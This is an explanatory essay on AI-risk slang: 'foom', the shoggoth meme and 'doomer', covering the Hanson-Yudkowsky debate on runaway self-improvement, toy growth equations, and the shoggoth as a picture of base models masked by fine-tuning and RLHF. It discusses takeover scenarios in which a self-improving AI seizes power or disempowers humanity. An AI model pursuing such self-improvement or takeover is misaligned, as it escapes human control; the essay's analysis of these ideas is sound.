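# Foom, shoggoth and doomer: how slang and memes affect the credibility of AI-risk warnings

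## The three terms and the claim that they cost AI safety credibility

"Foom", "shoggoth" and "doomer" are slang terms from the debate over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Foom means sudden, runaway growth in machine intelligence. The shoggoth is a monster from horror fiction that represents the AI systems behind chatbots in cartoons and on laptop stickers. A doomer is someone who thinks the catastrophe may well happen. Some people who worry about such a catastrophe suspect that this kind of slang makes it harder for others to take the risk seriously, and a few have asked their colleagues to stop using some of it.

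The word "foom", often written in capitals, seems to imitate a noise. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, suggests it may be the sound of a substance instantly swelling to a huge volume. The site treats the word as roughly synonymous with "hard takeoff", a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months, not decades. The mechanism people usually have in mind is an intelligence explosion, the older and more formal term for a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. The loop and the speed are separate ideas, because human engineers might produce a sudden leap without a loop, and a loop could begin slowly. Although "foom" sounds funny, it refers to a definite claim, and the people who took up the word used it as a technical nickname while they argued about that claim.

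Shoggoths are shapeless, many-eyed creatures in the stories of H. P. Lovecraft. In December 2022 a Twitter user drew one with a small smiley-face mask as a joke about how large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are trained to be polite assistants. The monster is the base model, which has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a passage will continue, and which will continue text in almost any voice. The mask is the assistant that further training produces. Lambert teaches the joke to students of model training as "necessary lore" in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, and his slides include shoggoth stickers from a party in December 2025.

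"Doomer" is a label for people. In *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a member of the forum LessWrong who writes as Ruby observes that those who fit the description call themselves doomers much less often than outsiders do, though Ruby adds that people surrounded by others who agree with them have little need of a label. The word also reminds Ruby of "boomer", as in the dismissive "OK boomer". People who use "doomer" don't agree on what it means. Ruby had taken it to mean someone who puts the chance of disaster above 80 per cent or so, but heard several definitions after asking around at a party. Some people use it for anyone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify real sacrifices to prevent it, others for someone who thinks extinction is probable, and others for someone who thinks it is inevitable and resistance is pointless. Hardly anyone in the AI debate holds that last view,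 but people often use "doomer" in that sense when they talk about climate change, so a newcomer may mistake people worried about AI for fatalists.

Insiders adopted "foom" and drew the shoggoth, and they could stop using both, but they can't retire "doomer" because most of the people who say it are outsiders. The word "doomer" also may not be what lowers a researcher's credibility, since someone who uses it may already have had a low opinion of that researcher.

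### The people behind the vocabulary

Much of this language comes from the rationalist community, which formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong. Its members draw on probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to reason better. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, and its users spent years writing long posts for one another before newspapers regularly covered AI risk. Unsurprisingly, they developed in-jokes and abbreviations.

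Yudkowsky also co-founded the nonprofit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's own account, it began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name in 2013. MIRI now regards human extinction as the default outcome and calls for a complete stop to AI development until someone has solved the problem. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into talking to politicians and the general public, so it has a practical reason to care how its warnings sound.

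Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement with many of the same members. In *Frequent questions & honest objections*, its organisers describe it as a project that uses scientific evidence and careful reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and then acts on the findings. Many members have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of those ways. The argument about sounding weird has run longest on the movement's online forum.

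Both groups use "p(doom)", which borrows mathematical notation, to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe of this kind. A LessWrong commenter seems to have written it first in 2009, and it reached the newspapers in 2023, after the release of OpenAI's model GPT-4. Estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave less than 0.01 per cent in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gave 10 to 20 per cent the same year, and Yudkowsky's figure is above 95 per cent. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a mean probability of 14.4 per cent and a median of 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power within a hundred years, which implies that a minority with high estimates pulled the average up.

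People who quote such numbers at each other are often answering different questions. They may disagree about what counts as doom, by what date, and whether to assume that anyone builds AI of human-level generality (AGI) in the first place. If only AGI could bring the catastrophe about, the sum is

p(doom) = p(AGI) × p(doom, given AGI).

Suppose someone thinks that AGI, if built, has a 50 per cent chance of leading to doom, and that the chance of AGI is 10 per cent by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2100. That person can truthfully report a p(doom) of 5 per cent for the 2030 deadline or 45 per cent for the 2100 deadline.

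Some effective altruists want to retire the expression for a different reason. They argue that explicit probabilities sound odd to most people, so attaching one to an already odd claim gives listeners a second reason to dismiss it. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change got a hearing without leading with such numbers. The best counterargument is that a number can correct a misunderstanding. Many sceptics think they are being told that a minuscule chance of an enormous disaster outweighs everything else, and a stated risk of 20 per cent makes clear that the argument doesn't depend on a minuscule chance.

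### The liability hypothesis

Strange-sounding talk is a reputational liability if it leads outsiders to take a group or its claims less seriously than they otherwise would. The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum that it does goes roughly as follows. People discount opinions that sound absurd, even when the evidence for them is good. The movement needs mainstream researchers to think about the dangers of their own work and policymakers to give its concerns some weight, but ideas that sound like science fiction put both groups off. Such ideas also make it easy for critics to caricature the movement and probably add to the impression that it is a cult.

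The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Proponents of the hypothesis would rather start with a more modest example, in which an AI does what someone asked but in a harmful way that nobody wanted, and mention the paperclips later, if at all. At least one reader of this advice recognised the pattern, having been sceptical until someone offered an example that did not seem exaggerated for effect.

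Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that the reactions these people fear do occur. A student on the same forum recalled a teacher explaining in an early university lecture how absurd the fear of AI was. *Alignment is hard communicating that is harder*, another forum essay, describes an imaginary scholar who finds the paperclip argument too weird to be good analytic philosophy and classes it as science fiction. As for the cult charge, a writer for Fast Company Middle East attributed the whole story of AI annihilation to "two interrelated movements with slightly cultish tendencies", one of which was effective altruism.

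Slang hardly figures in these cases, because the lecturer and the imagined philosopher balk at an idea. One participant in the forum argument made this point with the claim that when a lion kills a deer, the deer suffers, this is bad, and people should act to prevent it. The claim contains no jargon, but it still strikes most listeners as bizarre. He thought technical language might even make AI risk sound *less* strange, because people who hear that a goal-directed system may pursue an unwanted goal with catastrophic results can imagine something milder than an AI deliberately killing everyone.

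If he is right, replacing "foom" with "hard takeoff" would change little. His opponent reasonably replied that unfamiliar words do a separate harm, because they keep newcomers from checking the reasoning and let speakers repeat arguments they do not understand. They eventually agreed that "legible" was a better aim than "less weird", meaning that a speaker should give enough of the reasoning, in words the listener knows, for the conclusion to make sense. By that standard, "foom" works badly with strangers, but so do many established terms.

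### The case for admitting the strangeness

Others in the same circles think the mistake is trying to sound normal. One forum contributor wrote that a speaker with a far-out idea can either adjust the wording until it sounds ordinary or admit that the idea is a bit crazy and show that he knows how it comes across. The contributor preferred the second approach. If somebody brings up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, the contributor thought the speaker should answer that yes, more or less, that is the sort of thing we are trying to prevent.

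One argument for this is that a softened message leads people to support a different cause. A listener who has heard only about misbehaving recommendation algorithms may sensibly propose that technology companies keep a simple fallback system ready. One who has heard about malfunctioning weapons may campaign to ban autonomous ones. Both proposals might do some good, but neither would do much about a machine that outwits its makers.

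Careful marketing can also cause distrust. A critic in Salon (2022) warned readers about effective altruism's "huge emphasis on marketing". As evidence, the critic cited a recollection by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that early members had come to see the importance of good marketing around 2011 and had put more time into choosing a name. Readers who share this suspicion would also distrust a more polished vocabulary.

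The fullest recent statement is Nate Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which argues that listeners pick up on shame, and that people who mumble about extinction invite others to treat the belief as shameful. At a dinner he describes, his companions tentatively suggested to an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also reports that of seven national-security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached about their bluntly worded book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

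The result is striking, but the sample is small and filtered, as Soares partly concedes. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment on the book, and cold emails to celebrities mostly failed. He also describes urging the drafters of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, to speak openly of extinction. They did not, and the bill was vetoed. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, while a friend who helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial.

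His advice offers little support for using slang in any case. By courage he means naming the real problem plainly and politely, which doesn't require the word "foom". The monster drawing is harder to judge, because an openly joking picture might be a way of admitting how odd the subject is, or might just look flippant.

### From a word to a lost hearing

Anecdotes like these will not settle the matter, because they run the term, the idea and the speaker together. For a term to damage the credibility of AI-risk warnings, four things have to happen in order:

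1. An outsider meets the term.
2. The outsider reads it in a certain way, for instance as silly, sinister or cultish.
3. The outsider thinks less of the speaker or the claim *because of* the term.
4. The outsider acts differently as a result, say by skipping the meeting or opposing the bill.

Any step in this chain can fail. A word used only on LessWrong can't hurt AI safety's credibility with a senator who has never heard of the site. The shoggoth has clearly reached a wider audience. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reprints a reporter's account of noticing the creature on an AI executive's laptop and hearing that it was "the most important meme in A.I." People interpret the drawing differently. O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, took it to show creatures indifferent to humanity that only pretend to care.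 Its creator had told the *New York Times* that the monster was perhaps just unknowable, and not necessarily evil or even sentient.

People tend to assume the third step, that a reader who thinks badly of the term will find the warning less credible. Imagine that a senator's aide finds the phrase "risk of foom" in a researcher's memo, takes it for a comic-book sound effect and laughs. The term has reached her and she has read it unkindly, which are the first two steps. She then telephones the researcher, who explains that AI might go from human level to far beyond it within months, and gives his reasons. Another aide, equally sceptical, has a copy of the memo with "hard takeoff" in place of "foom". He hears the same reasons and reaches the same verdict. The word "foom" made the researcher look silly for a moment, but it didn't make his warning less credible. This holds even if both aides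 decide that the claim is nonsense, because the term didn't cause them to reject it.

A comic name does not always keep an idea from being taken seriously. A reader replying to *Anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, a forum post against the word, pointed out that "Brexit" began, as he remembered it, as a joking play on "Grexit". He added that "YIMBY", the silly name of a movement for more housebuilding, has not stopped its supporters from getting policies enacted. *Behold the AI shoggoth*, by Farrell and Shalizi, uses Lovecraft's monster in a sober argument about markets and bureaucracies. These examples don't show how often a silly name hurts a cause, because nobody keeps a list of the causes that chose one and failed.

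## Foom: a comic-sounding name for runaway self-improvement

"Foom" entered the AI debate in late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly and whether the first machine to do so might end up running the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by MIRI, reprints the posts and some later material in 62 chapters. A LessWrong wiki page with the same title lists two sequels, a face-to-face debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and a 2014 post by Hanson.

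Nobody has established who first applied the word "foom" to AI. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found no use earlier than a Hanson post of 19 November 2008. The book of the debate dates Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" to 10 November, but this is probably a misprint for 19 November, because the post opens with a sentence Hanson had published on 18 November and complains that it got no response. Under another Hanson post of 19 November, Yudkowsky left a comment that calls the dawn of life "Life Go FOOM", but the book doesn't date the comment. Either man could have written the word first, or picked it up from the other in conversation, since they had discussed the subject at a conference in Oxford before the debate began. A glossary for general readers in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, credits Yudkowsky with coining the word but gives no source.

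Hanson, who doubted foom, used the word more prominently than Yudkowsky, who believed in it. Hanson put it in three chapter titles, while Yudkowsky gave his chapters titles such as "Recursive Self-Improvement", "Hard Takeoff" and "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". A sceptic may enjoy a slightly comic title for a view he doubts, but Hanson also wrote "Emulations Go Foom" about the scenario he thought likelier, in which engineers copy human brains into computers. MIRI seems to have worried more about the word "singularity". One of Yudkowsky's chapters is titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", but the web address of the original post has "optimization and the singularity". Apparently the editors replaced "singularity", which MIRI dropped from its own name the same year, and kept "foom" for the cover.

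### The claim behind the noise

Hanson had asked Yudkowsky to make the case for a sudden, all-powerful AI. When Yudkowsky didn't answer, Hanson summarized the case himself in a post that uses the word "foom" in its title but not in the argument. According to his summary, a machine can rewrite its whole program and redesign its hardware, whereas people understand their brains so poorly that they can do little more than think new thoughts. A mind with no fixed limit that concentrates on improving itself can probably keep going, slowly while it is stupid and faster as it gets smarter. A system that grows at a faster rate eventually overtakes the others, however far behind it starts. So if the advantage is large enough, a single computer could go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world in a few days.

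Yudkowsky replied in a comment he admitted was rushed. He thought the outcome depended on a threshold. He considered an AI that puts much of its effort into getting better at having ideas. Any reasonable curve drawn from the history of evolution and invention and fitted to that AI, he wrote, is flat below the threshold and "FOOM" above it. He illustrated this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, a graph of the distance covered is a straight line. If the speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the graph would be an exponential curve. Elsewhere he compared the difference to that between spending the interest on a bond and using it to buy more bonds.

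He expected an AI to behave like the second wheelbarrow because of an unusual reading of history, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint from June 2008. Natural selection produced cats, which did nothing to improve natural selection. Scientists make discoveries that lead to more discoveries, but they do it with much the same brains as the first farmers. In each case, the process that produces new things stays the same while its products accumulate. On rare occasions a product does improve the process, as sexual reproduction did for evolution and writing did for people, and then progress speeds up. An AI that could redesign its own reasoning would have no fixed part. If it were too weak to do this well, nothing would happen, just as if you told a chimpanzee to rewrite its brain.

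One objection to foom is that each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had acted on the human line with roughly constant pressure, and had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. That is some evidence against steep diminishing returns, but it comes from one lineage and one process, and software need not resemble either. He also thought a good theory had to explain the failures of self-improvement. EURISKO, an early program that could modify its own rules, eventually stopped making progress. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can't keep getting faster by optimising its own code. He described the whole argument as an analogy that supported only qualitative predictions, so he was willing to say that progress ought to speed up, but not by how much.

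### The feedback loop as an equation

A short equation shows why so much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the AI's capability, t is time in years, k sets the basic pace, and p measures how strongly current capability contributes to further progress. With p = 0 there is no feedback, and the AI improves by the same amount every year. With p = 1 it improves at a rate proportional to its current capability. With p = 2, an AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast.

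Suppose I = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year. If p = 1, the solution is I = e^(0.1t), which gives about 2.7 after ten years. Capability doubles roughly every seven years for as long as the rule holds. If p = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes five years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These infinitely many periods add up to exactly ten years. Capability is 10 after nine years and has no finite value at ten.

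This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because capability has no agreed unit, nobody has measured p for an AI that improves itself, and a real machine would hit physical limits long before it reached infinity. The example does show that a runaway can look undramatic at first. After five years the two cases are at 1.6 and 2, and an observer with noisy measurements could hardly tell them apart.

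*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another obstacle to the runaway case: the generation time, which is how long it takes to design a better AI, build it and set it to work on the next one. Infinitely many doublings can't fit into ten years unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The paper concludes that growth towards a vertical asymptote, the kind that p = 2 produces, is harder to achieve than recent models based on economics would suggest. It also draws attention to a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

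The effect is visible if the AI follows the p = 2 rule but benefits from its own improvements only once a year.

| Years | p = 1 | p = 2, continuous feedback | p = 2, feedback once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | no finite value | 6.1 |
| 12 | 3.3 | – | about 20 |
| 14 | 4.1 | – | about 400 |

In the last column nothing becomes infinite, and the tenth year passes without incident. Four years later capability is about 65 times higher anyway.

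*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the observation that people increasingly use AI to help with AI research, so a weak form of the self-improvement loop already exists. The paper makes the most extreme version of foom seem less likely than some recent models imply, but it doesn't rule out a very fast rise.

### Hanson's objection

The equation has only one I, so it doesn't distinguish growth in a single project from growth across the whole economy. Hanson's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about which of these to expect. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that makes tools useful for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret, uses each round of tools to build the next, and plans to emerge once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson then asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even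 a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought one real team had come close to trying this. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that Engelbart saw much of the future before others did. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

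Hanson also listed conditions that help or stop one competitor from pulling far ahead. A few crucial design choices help the leader, and so does a resource that the first arrival can grab and defend. Leaks of information, common standards and dependence on other firms hold the leader back. He believed farming and industry had spread their gains much more widely than earlier revolutions because information leaked more easily. If AI research works the same way, other laboratories will soon copy any good trick that one of them finds, and the growth will show up across the economy.

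Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this helped explain why human brains came to dominate the world and Engelbart did not. The mouse helped Engelbart's team work somewhat faster but did not improve the brains that did the inventing.

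Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10 per cent. These numbers reflect their time, when the two men expected machine intelligence to come from hand-written programs or copies of human brains, neither of which describes today's language models.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact, that it would probably arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson also expected rapid change. He saw history as a series of growth modes that began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and he thought the next mode would take over within a few years of its appearance and double the world economy every week to month. An economy that doubles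 every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. An outsider looking for a more conventional view than Yudkowsky's "FOOM" would not have found it in Hanson, an economist whose forecast was almost as strange. Yudkowsky once suggested that Hanson should have called a post "Local vs. Global Takeoff", which would also have been a decent title for their debate.

Much of the rest of the debate was about what counts as evidence. Hanson relied on the study of economic growth, whose concepts thousands of researchers had tested over decades, and complained that Yudkowsky had made up his own. He also tested Yudkowsky's concepts against history. They seemed to imply that the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps look similar in size. They also seemed to make writing the cause of farming, although few early farmers could write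 and what they wrote did little to improve farming. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson advised anyone faced with a new scenario such as AI foom to compare it with many existing models and past cases. Until people saw an AI grow substantially by its own efforts, he thought, growth theory should shape ideas about foom much more than the reverse.

Yudkowsky's best reply was that a trend depends on whatever produces it. Human engineers, whose brains all ran at the same speed, produced Moore's law, the steady increase in computing power per chip. If minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, he saw no reason to expect the old trend to continue. Hanson could answer that growth theory has survived large changes in who does the work, from foragers to farmers to factory hands. The central disagreement is whether replacing the inventors is another change of that kind.

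### How the meaning drifted

Users of LessWrong and related forums have never agreed on what sound "foom" represents. One asked whether it was an acronym. Another found a dictionary entry for the sound of a muffled explosion and objected that an AI explosion would hardly be muffled. A third thought of shaving foam. Someone asked why it wasn't "BOOM" and got a quotation from Lewis Carroll in reply, about people who meet a Boojum and "softly and suddenly vanish away". The Listener says the word imitates something disappearing upward at incomprehensible speed.

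A LessWrong author reviewing the community's terminology later spelled foom out as "Fast Onset of Overwhelming Mastery". The acronym looks like an afterthought, because in "AI Go Foom" the word is plainly a sound effect, like "bang". Other forum users had suggested "Friendly Optimisation Of the Multiverse" while inventing joke names for an organisation.

People have disagreed about what "foom" means. The foreword to the 2013 book uses it for the process of AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. But Yudkowsky once wrote that "FOOM" means being far smarter than anything else around and able to deliver decades of technological progress in a short time. A forum critic pointed out that this is a level of ability, which an AI could reach gradually. The person he was arguing with preferred to define foom as an optimisation process that optimises itself in an open-ended way, at any speed.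 "Open-ended" was meant to exclude a compiler that makes itself a little faster and then stops.

Defining foom by its speed is difficult. Someone proposed that "quickly" should mean "inside six weeks", but a commenter objected that this was no use without also saying how capable everybody was at the start. One attempt at an exact definition counted a jump as sudden if the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used in the largest training run rose more than ten-thousandfold within a year. Another writer kept "foom" for an AI that improves itself independently, and introduced "zoom" for the earlier stage, when AI speeds up research only by working alongside people.

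The word's meaning also grew to include a catastrophe. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique on LessWrong, uses "foom" for an AI that becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours and then disempowers or destroys humanity. In the 2008 argument, Yudkowsky treated the danger as a separate step, insisting that a machine more powerful than any other might still be friendly. By contrast, the community's wiki entry on *AI Takeoff* gives "AI FOOM" as a casual name for the whole transition from human-level to superintelligent AI, including a "soft" version that could last for decades.

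Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond it over five years, human engineers do most of the work, and nobody is harmed. This is a foom in the wiki's usage, and the final machine has FOOMed by Yudkowsky's definition. People who require the AI to have improved itself would not call it a foom, and neither would the critic who took the word to mean a massacre within the week.

The word's vagueness is a more practical problem than its funny sound. A policymaker who hears that AI may "foom" can't tell what to look for or what would show that the speaker was wrong. Two experts can also appear to disagree when they have different events in mind. For example, an argument that no AI could outgrow civilisation in an afternoon doesn't show that one couldn't do so in two years. People who worry about the two-year version may reasonably feel that their critics have missed the point, and the critics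 may just as reasonably suspect them of having changed their claim.

### The dispute over the name

People inside the community complained about the word at least as readily as outsiders did. One forum user asked why it was always in capitals, and whether they could find a name that "doesn't sound like a sci-fi nerd in need of Ritalin". The replies considered existing alternatives. Some people also used "intelligence explosion" for steady exponential growth of the sort the futurist Ray Kurzweil describes, while "hard takeoff" described the speed but not the loop of self-improvement. One participant preferred to keep the two ideas separate, because most of what he wanted to say applied either to any sudden leap or to any self-improving machine. Another agreed in part but thought people discussed the combination often enough to justify a short name like foom, however it sounded.

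The Effective Altruism Forum post against the word got a cooler reception. One commenter began by saying they weren't sure who the author was arguing with. Another reader agreed that "fast takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" meant about the same thing and said people already used them in formal settings. He didn't see a big problem, but he welcomed a nudge for people who never consider how their language affects an audience. The post also took some of the word's history from GPT-4, including an origin in a book published years after people had started using the word.

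The most sympathetic case for dropping the word comes from the LessWrong author who supplied the acronym. The author liked Yudkowsky's "goofy literary flair" and thought foom described a likely event, but doubted that many people liked silly terms in serious discussions. Listeners will tolerate only so much strangeness, and the claim that humanity must stop building general AI or die uses up most of that tolerance. The author therefore suggested "sudden capabilities increase" because it is boring.

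The same author also wanted to abandon "intelligence explosion", again because people find it silly and never get as far as the model behind it. The author thought "recursive self-improvement" sounded like a self-help book and "singularity" only added confusion. The author preferred "value lock-in", the point after which nobody can change the values that determine the long-term future, but admitted that the definition was confusing. It is hard to know where to stop when removing words that might amuse outsiders, and much of the supposedly formal vocabulary goes too.

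The main defence of the word is that silly names have succeeded elsewhere. The reader who cited Brexit and YIMBY gave more examples. "Junk bonds" probably got their name from the man who popularised them, and start-ups are proud to be called "unicorns". Opponents of Florida's House Bill 1557 called it the "Don't Say Gay" bill, and the reader thought the nickname had turned respectable people against the bill. The forum post had cited "woke" as a name that harmed its cause, but the reader replied that critics of wokeness had built an international coalition around the word even though it was a bit silly.

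The list does show that an idea can survive a silly name, but it is a less helpful guide to "foom", because most of these names are easy to work out or describe something the audience could already see. "Brexit" combines "Britain" and "exit", and anyone can quickly learn that YIMBY stands for "yes in my back yard". Nobody had to be convinced that Britain could leave the European Union before arguing about whether it should. Junk bonds existed, and a buyer could check what they paid. Foom is hypothetical, so the speaker has to persuade people that it could happen at all, and the name doesn't help them imagine it.

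"Don't Say Gay" is the closest comparison, since the people who used it were warning others about something they feared. The nickname worked as a warning because people who had never read the bill could tell from it roughly what was supposed to be wrong. "Foom" doesn't convey any objection and, if anything, sounds fun. "Woke" is a poor comparison for a different reason, which is that its silliness helped the movement's opponents. This suggests that "foom" could be useful to someone who wanted to mock the idea, and that "foomer", for a person who believes in it, would perhaps be even more useful.

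### Whether the formal words do better

Sober terms can mislead too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped to popularise "slow takeoff" for AI progress without sudden jumps. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, another LessWrong post, objects that this isn't what "slow" normally means. A smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than a jumpy one, because developers use AI for AI research throughout, whereas in a jumpy takeoff they may not do so seriously until near the end. The post says that LessWrong users have wasted a great deal of time talking past each other because of the term, and raises the concern that policymakers are now learning the same vocabulary.

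They have good reason to worry. "Foom" makes the speaker sound less dignified, but an official who hears it will probably ask what it means. An official who hears "slow takeoff" has no reason to ask, and may go home believing there are decades to prepare when the speaker meant a steady rise that could be over in a few years. The official and the speaker may both fail to notice the misunderstanding.

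Some of the formal terms have lasted better than "foom". The abstract of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "intelligence explosion" and "feedback loop" instead, and the keywords include "recursive self-improvement" and its abbreviation, RSI. "Foom" would cover both growth with a vertical asymptote and growth that is merely faster than exponential, which the paper needs to distinguish. Its author could use "intelligence explosion" as the general term and then specify which kind was meant.

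Replacing "foom" with a more respectable term may make less difference to the general public. The Listener defines "hard take-off", "intelligence explosion" and "foom" in a single entry, as the hypothetical moment when an AI becomes able to improve itself and "rockets from human-level to god-like intelligence". A reader who laughs at that entry might be laughing at "foom" or at "god-like intelligence", which would still be in the definition if the editor had left "foom" out.

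## Shoggoth: a monster drawing that stands for language models

"Foom" names an event that may never happen, whereas the shoggoth is a picture of software that people already use.

The shoggoth comes from *At the mountains of madness*, by Lovecraft (1936), a horror story that *Astounding Stories* serialised in three monthly parts. Two explorers find a dead stone city in Antarctica, with murals that record the history of its builders, extraterrestrials called the Old Ones. The Old Ones manufactured shoggoths as slaves. A shoggoth is a mass of black jelly that can grow eyes or limbs as the job requires. The Old Ones controlled the shoggoths by hypnosis, but over time some developed minds of their own and rebelled, and the revolts helped to bring down the Old Ones' civilisation.

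When the explorers arrive, the Old Ones have gone and the shoggoths still roam the tunnels. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, a 2026 essay by hedonicescalator, points out that the shoggoths carve clumsy copies of their masters' murals and call out in their masters' voices, having no voice of their own. They used to take orders in language, though it is unclear what language meant to them. Lovecraft gives no motive for their revolt, and the essay treats it as closer to a malfunction than a bid for freedom. These details suit a language model rather well, since it learns to talk by copying people. Popular versions of the monster usually leave out this mimicry, though they keep the tentacles.

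### The drawing and its first variants

On 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user wrote that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and had modified it to make it understandable. Another user, Tetraspace, replied with a drawing of two monsters side by side. The left one is labelled "GPT-3", and the right one, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", is the same monster with a smiley-face mask on one tentacle. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly. The post collected about 620 likes in a little over two months, according to *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme.

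The drawing is based less on Lovecraft than its name suggests. In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a 2024 study of the meme, Goujon and Ricci traced the outline to Gl'bgolyb, a colossal beast from the webcomic *Homestuck*. Tetraspace drew the shoggoth in Microsoft Paint, partly as a tribute to the comic's author and partly because Paint is quick. The drawing's "GPT-3" label is slightly wrong, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5.

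Tetraspace has given two reasons for choosing the monster. One, which O'Toole quotes from the *New York Times*, is that the monster may be unknowable. The other, reported by CNBC, is that Lovecraft's monsters are indifferent to people, and Tetraspace thinks powerful future AI will probably be too. Someone can accept that nobody understands these systems very well and still doubt that their successors will be indifferent to human life. The drawing doesn't separate the two claims, and people who share it may mean only one of them.

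Others soon altered the picture. In mid-January 2023 a user called Janus gave the masked monster a speech bubble politely explaining that it only does what its creators engineered it to do. Later that month a coloured version appeared, with a greenish body and an acid-yellow smile. The best-known version came on 5 February from a user called anthrupad, who drew the monster in much more detail and labelled its parts.

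### One question through three stages of training

In anthrupad's drawing, a small human face sticks out of a huge mass of eyes and tentacles, and a yellow smiley hangs from the end of a feeler coming out of the face's mouth. Arrows label the mass "unsupervised learning", the face "supervised fine-tuning" and the smiley "RLHF (cherry on top)". These are the three stages of training that turned a text predictor into ChatGPT. Suppose someone asks a model at each stage, "My smoke alarm keeps chirping. How do I make it stop?"

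In the first stage, also called pretraining, the developer has the base model guess its way through text from the internet one word at a time. After every guess a procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right word becomes more likely. The finished base model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of a whole continuation is the product of these:

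P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × …

A question about a chirping alarm looks like the start of a forum thread, so a likely continuation is another user complaining that theirs chirps too. The base model may well contain the right answer, but it continues text rather than answering questions. A user once got a stupid reply from such a model, then got a clever one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, because the new prompt looked like the start of a different document.

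In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of examples, each a question followed by a good answer. The model still learns by guessing the next word, but a helpful answer follows every question in these examples, so a helpful reply becomes the likely continuation.

For RLHF, people compare several answers to the same question and pick the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences and gives any answer a score, r. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

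new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β).

In an invented example for the smoke alarm, the four scores are −2, −2, −1 and +1, and β is 1.

| Continuation | Base model | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another user complains about the same noise | 60% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Somebody makes a joke | 25% | 1% | 0.1% |
| "Take the battery out and leave it out" | 10% | 45% | 10.8% |
| "Put in a new battery and press the test button" | 5% | 50% | 88.7% |

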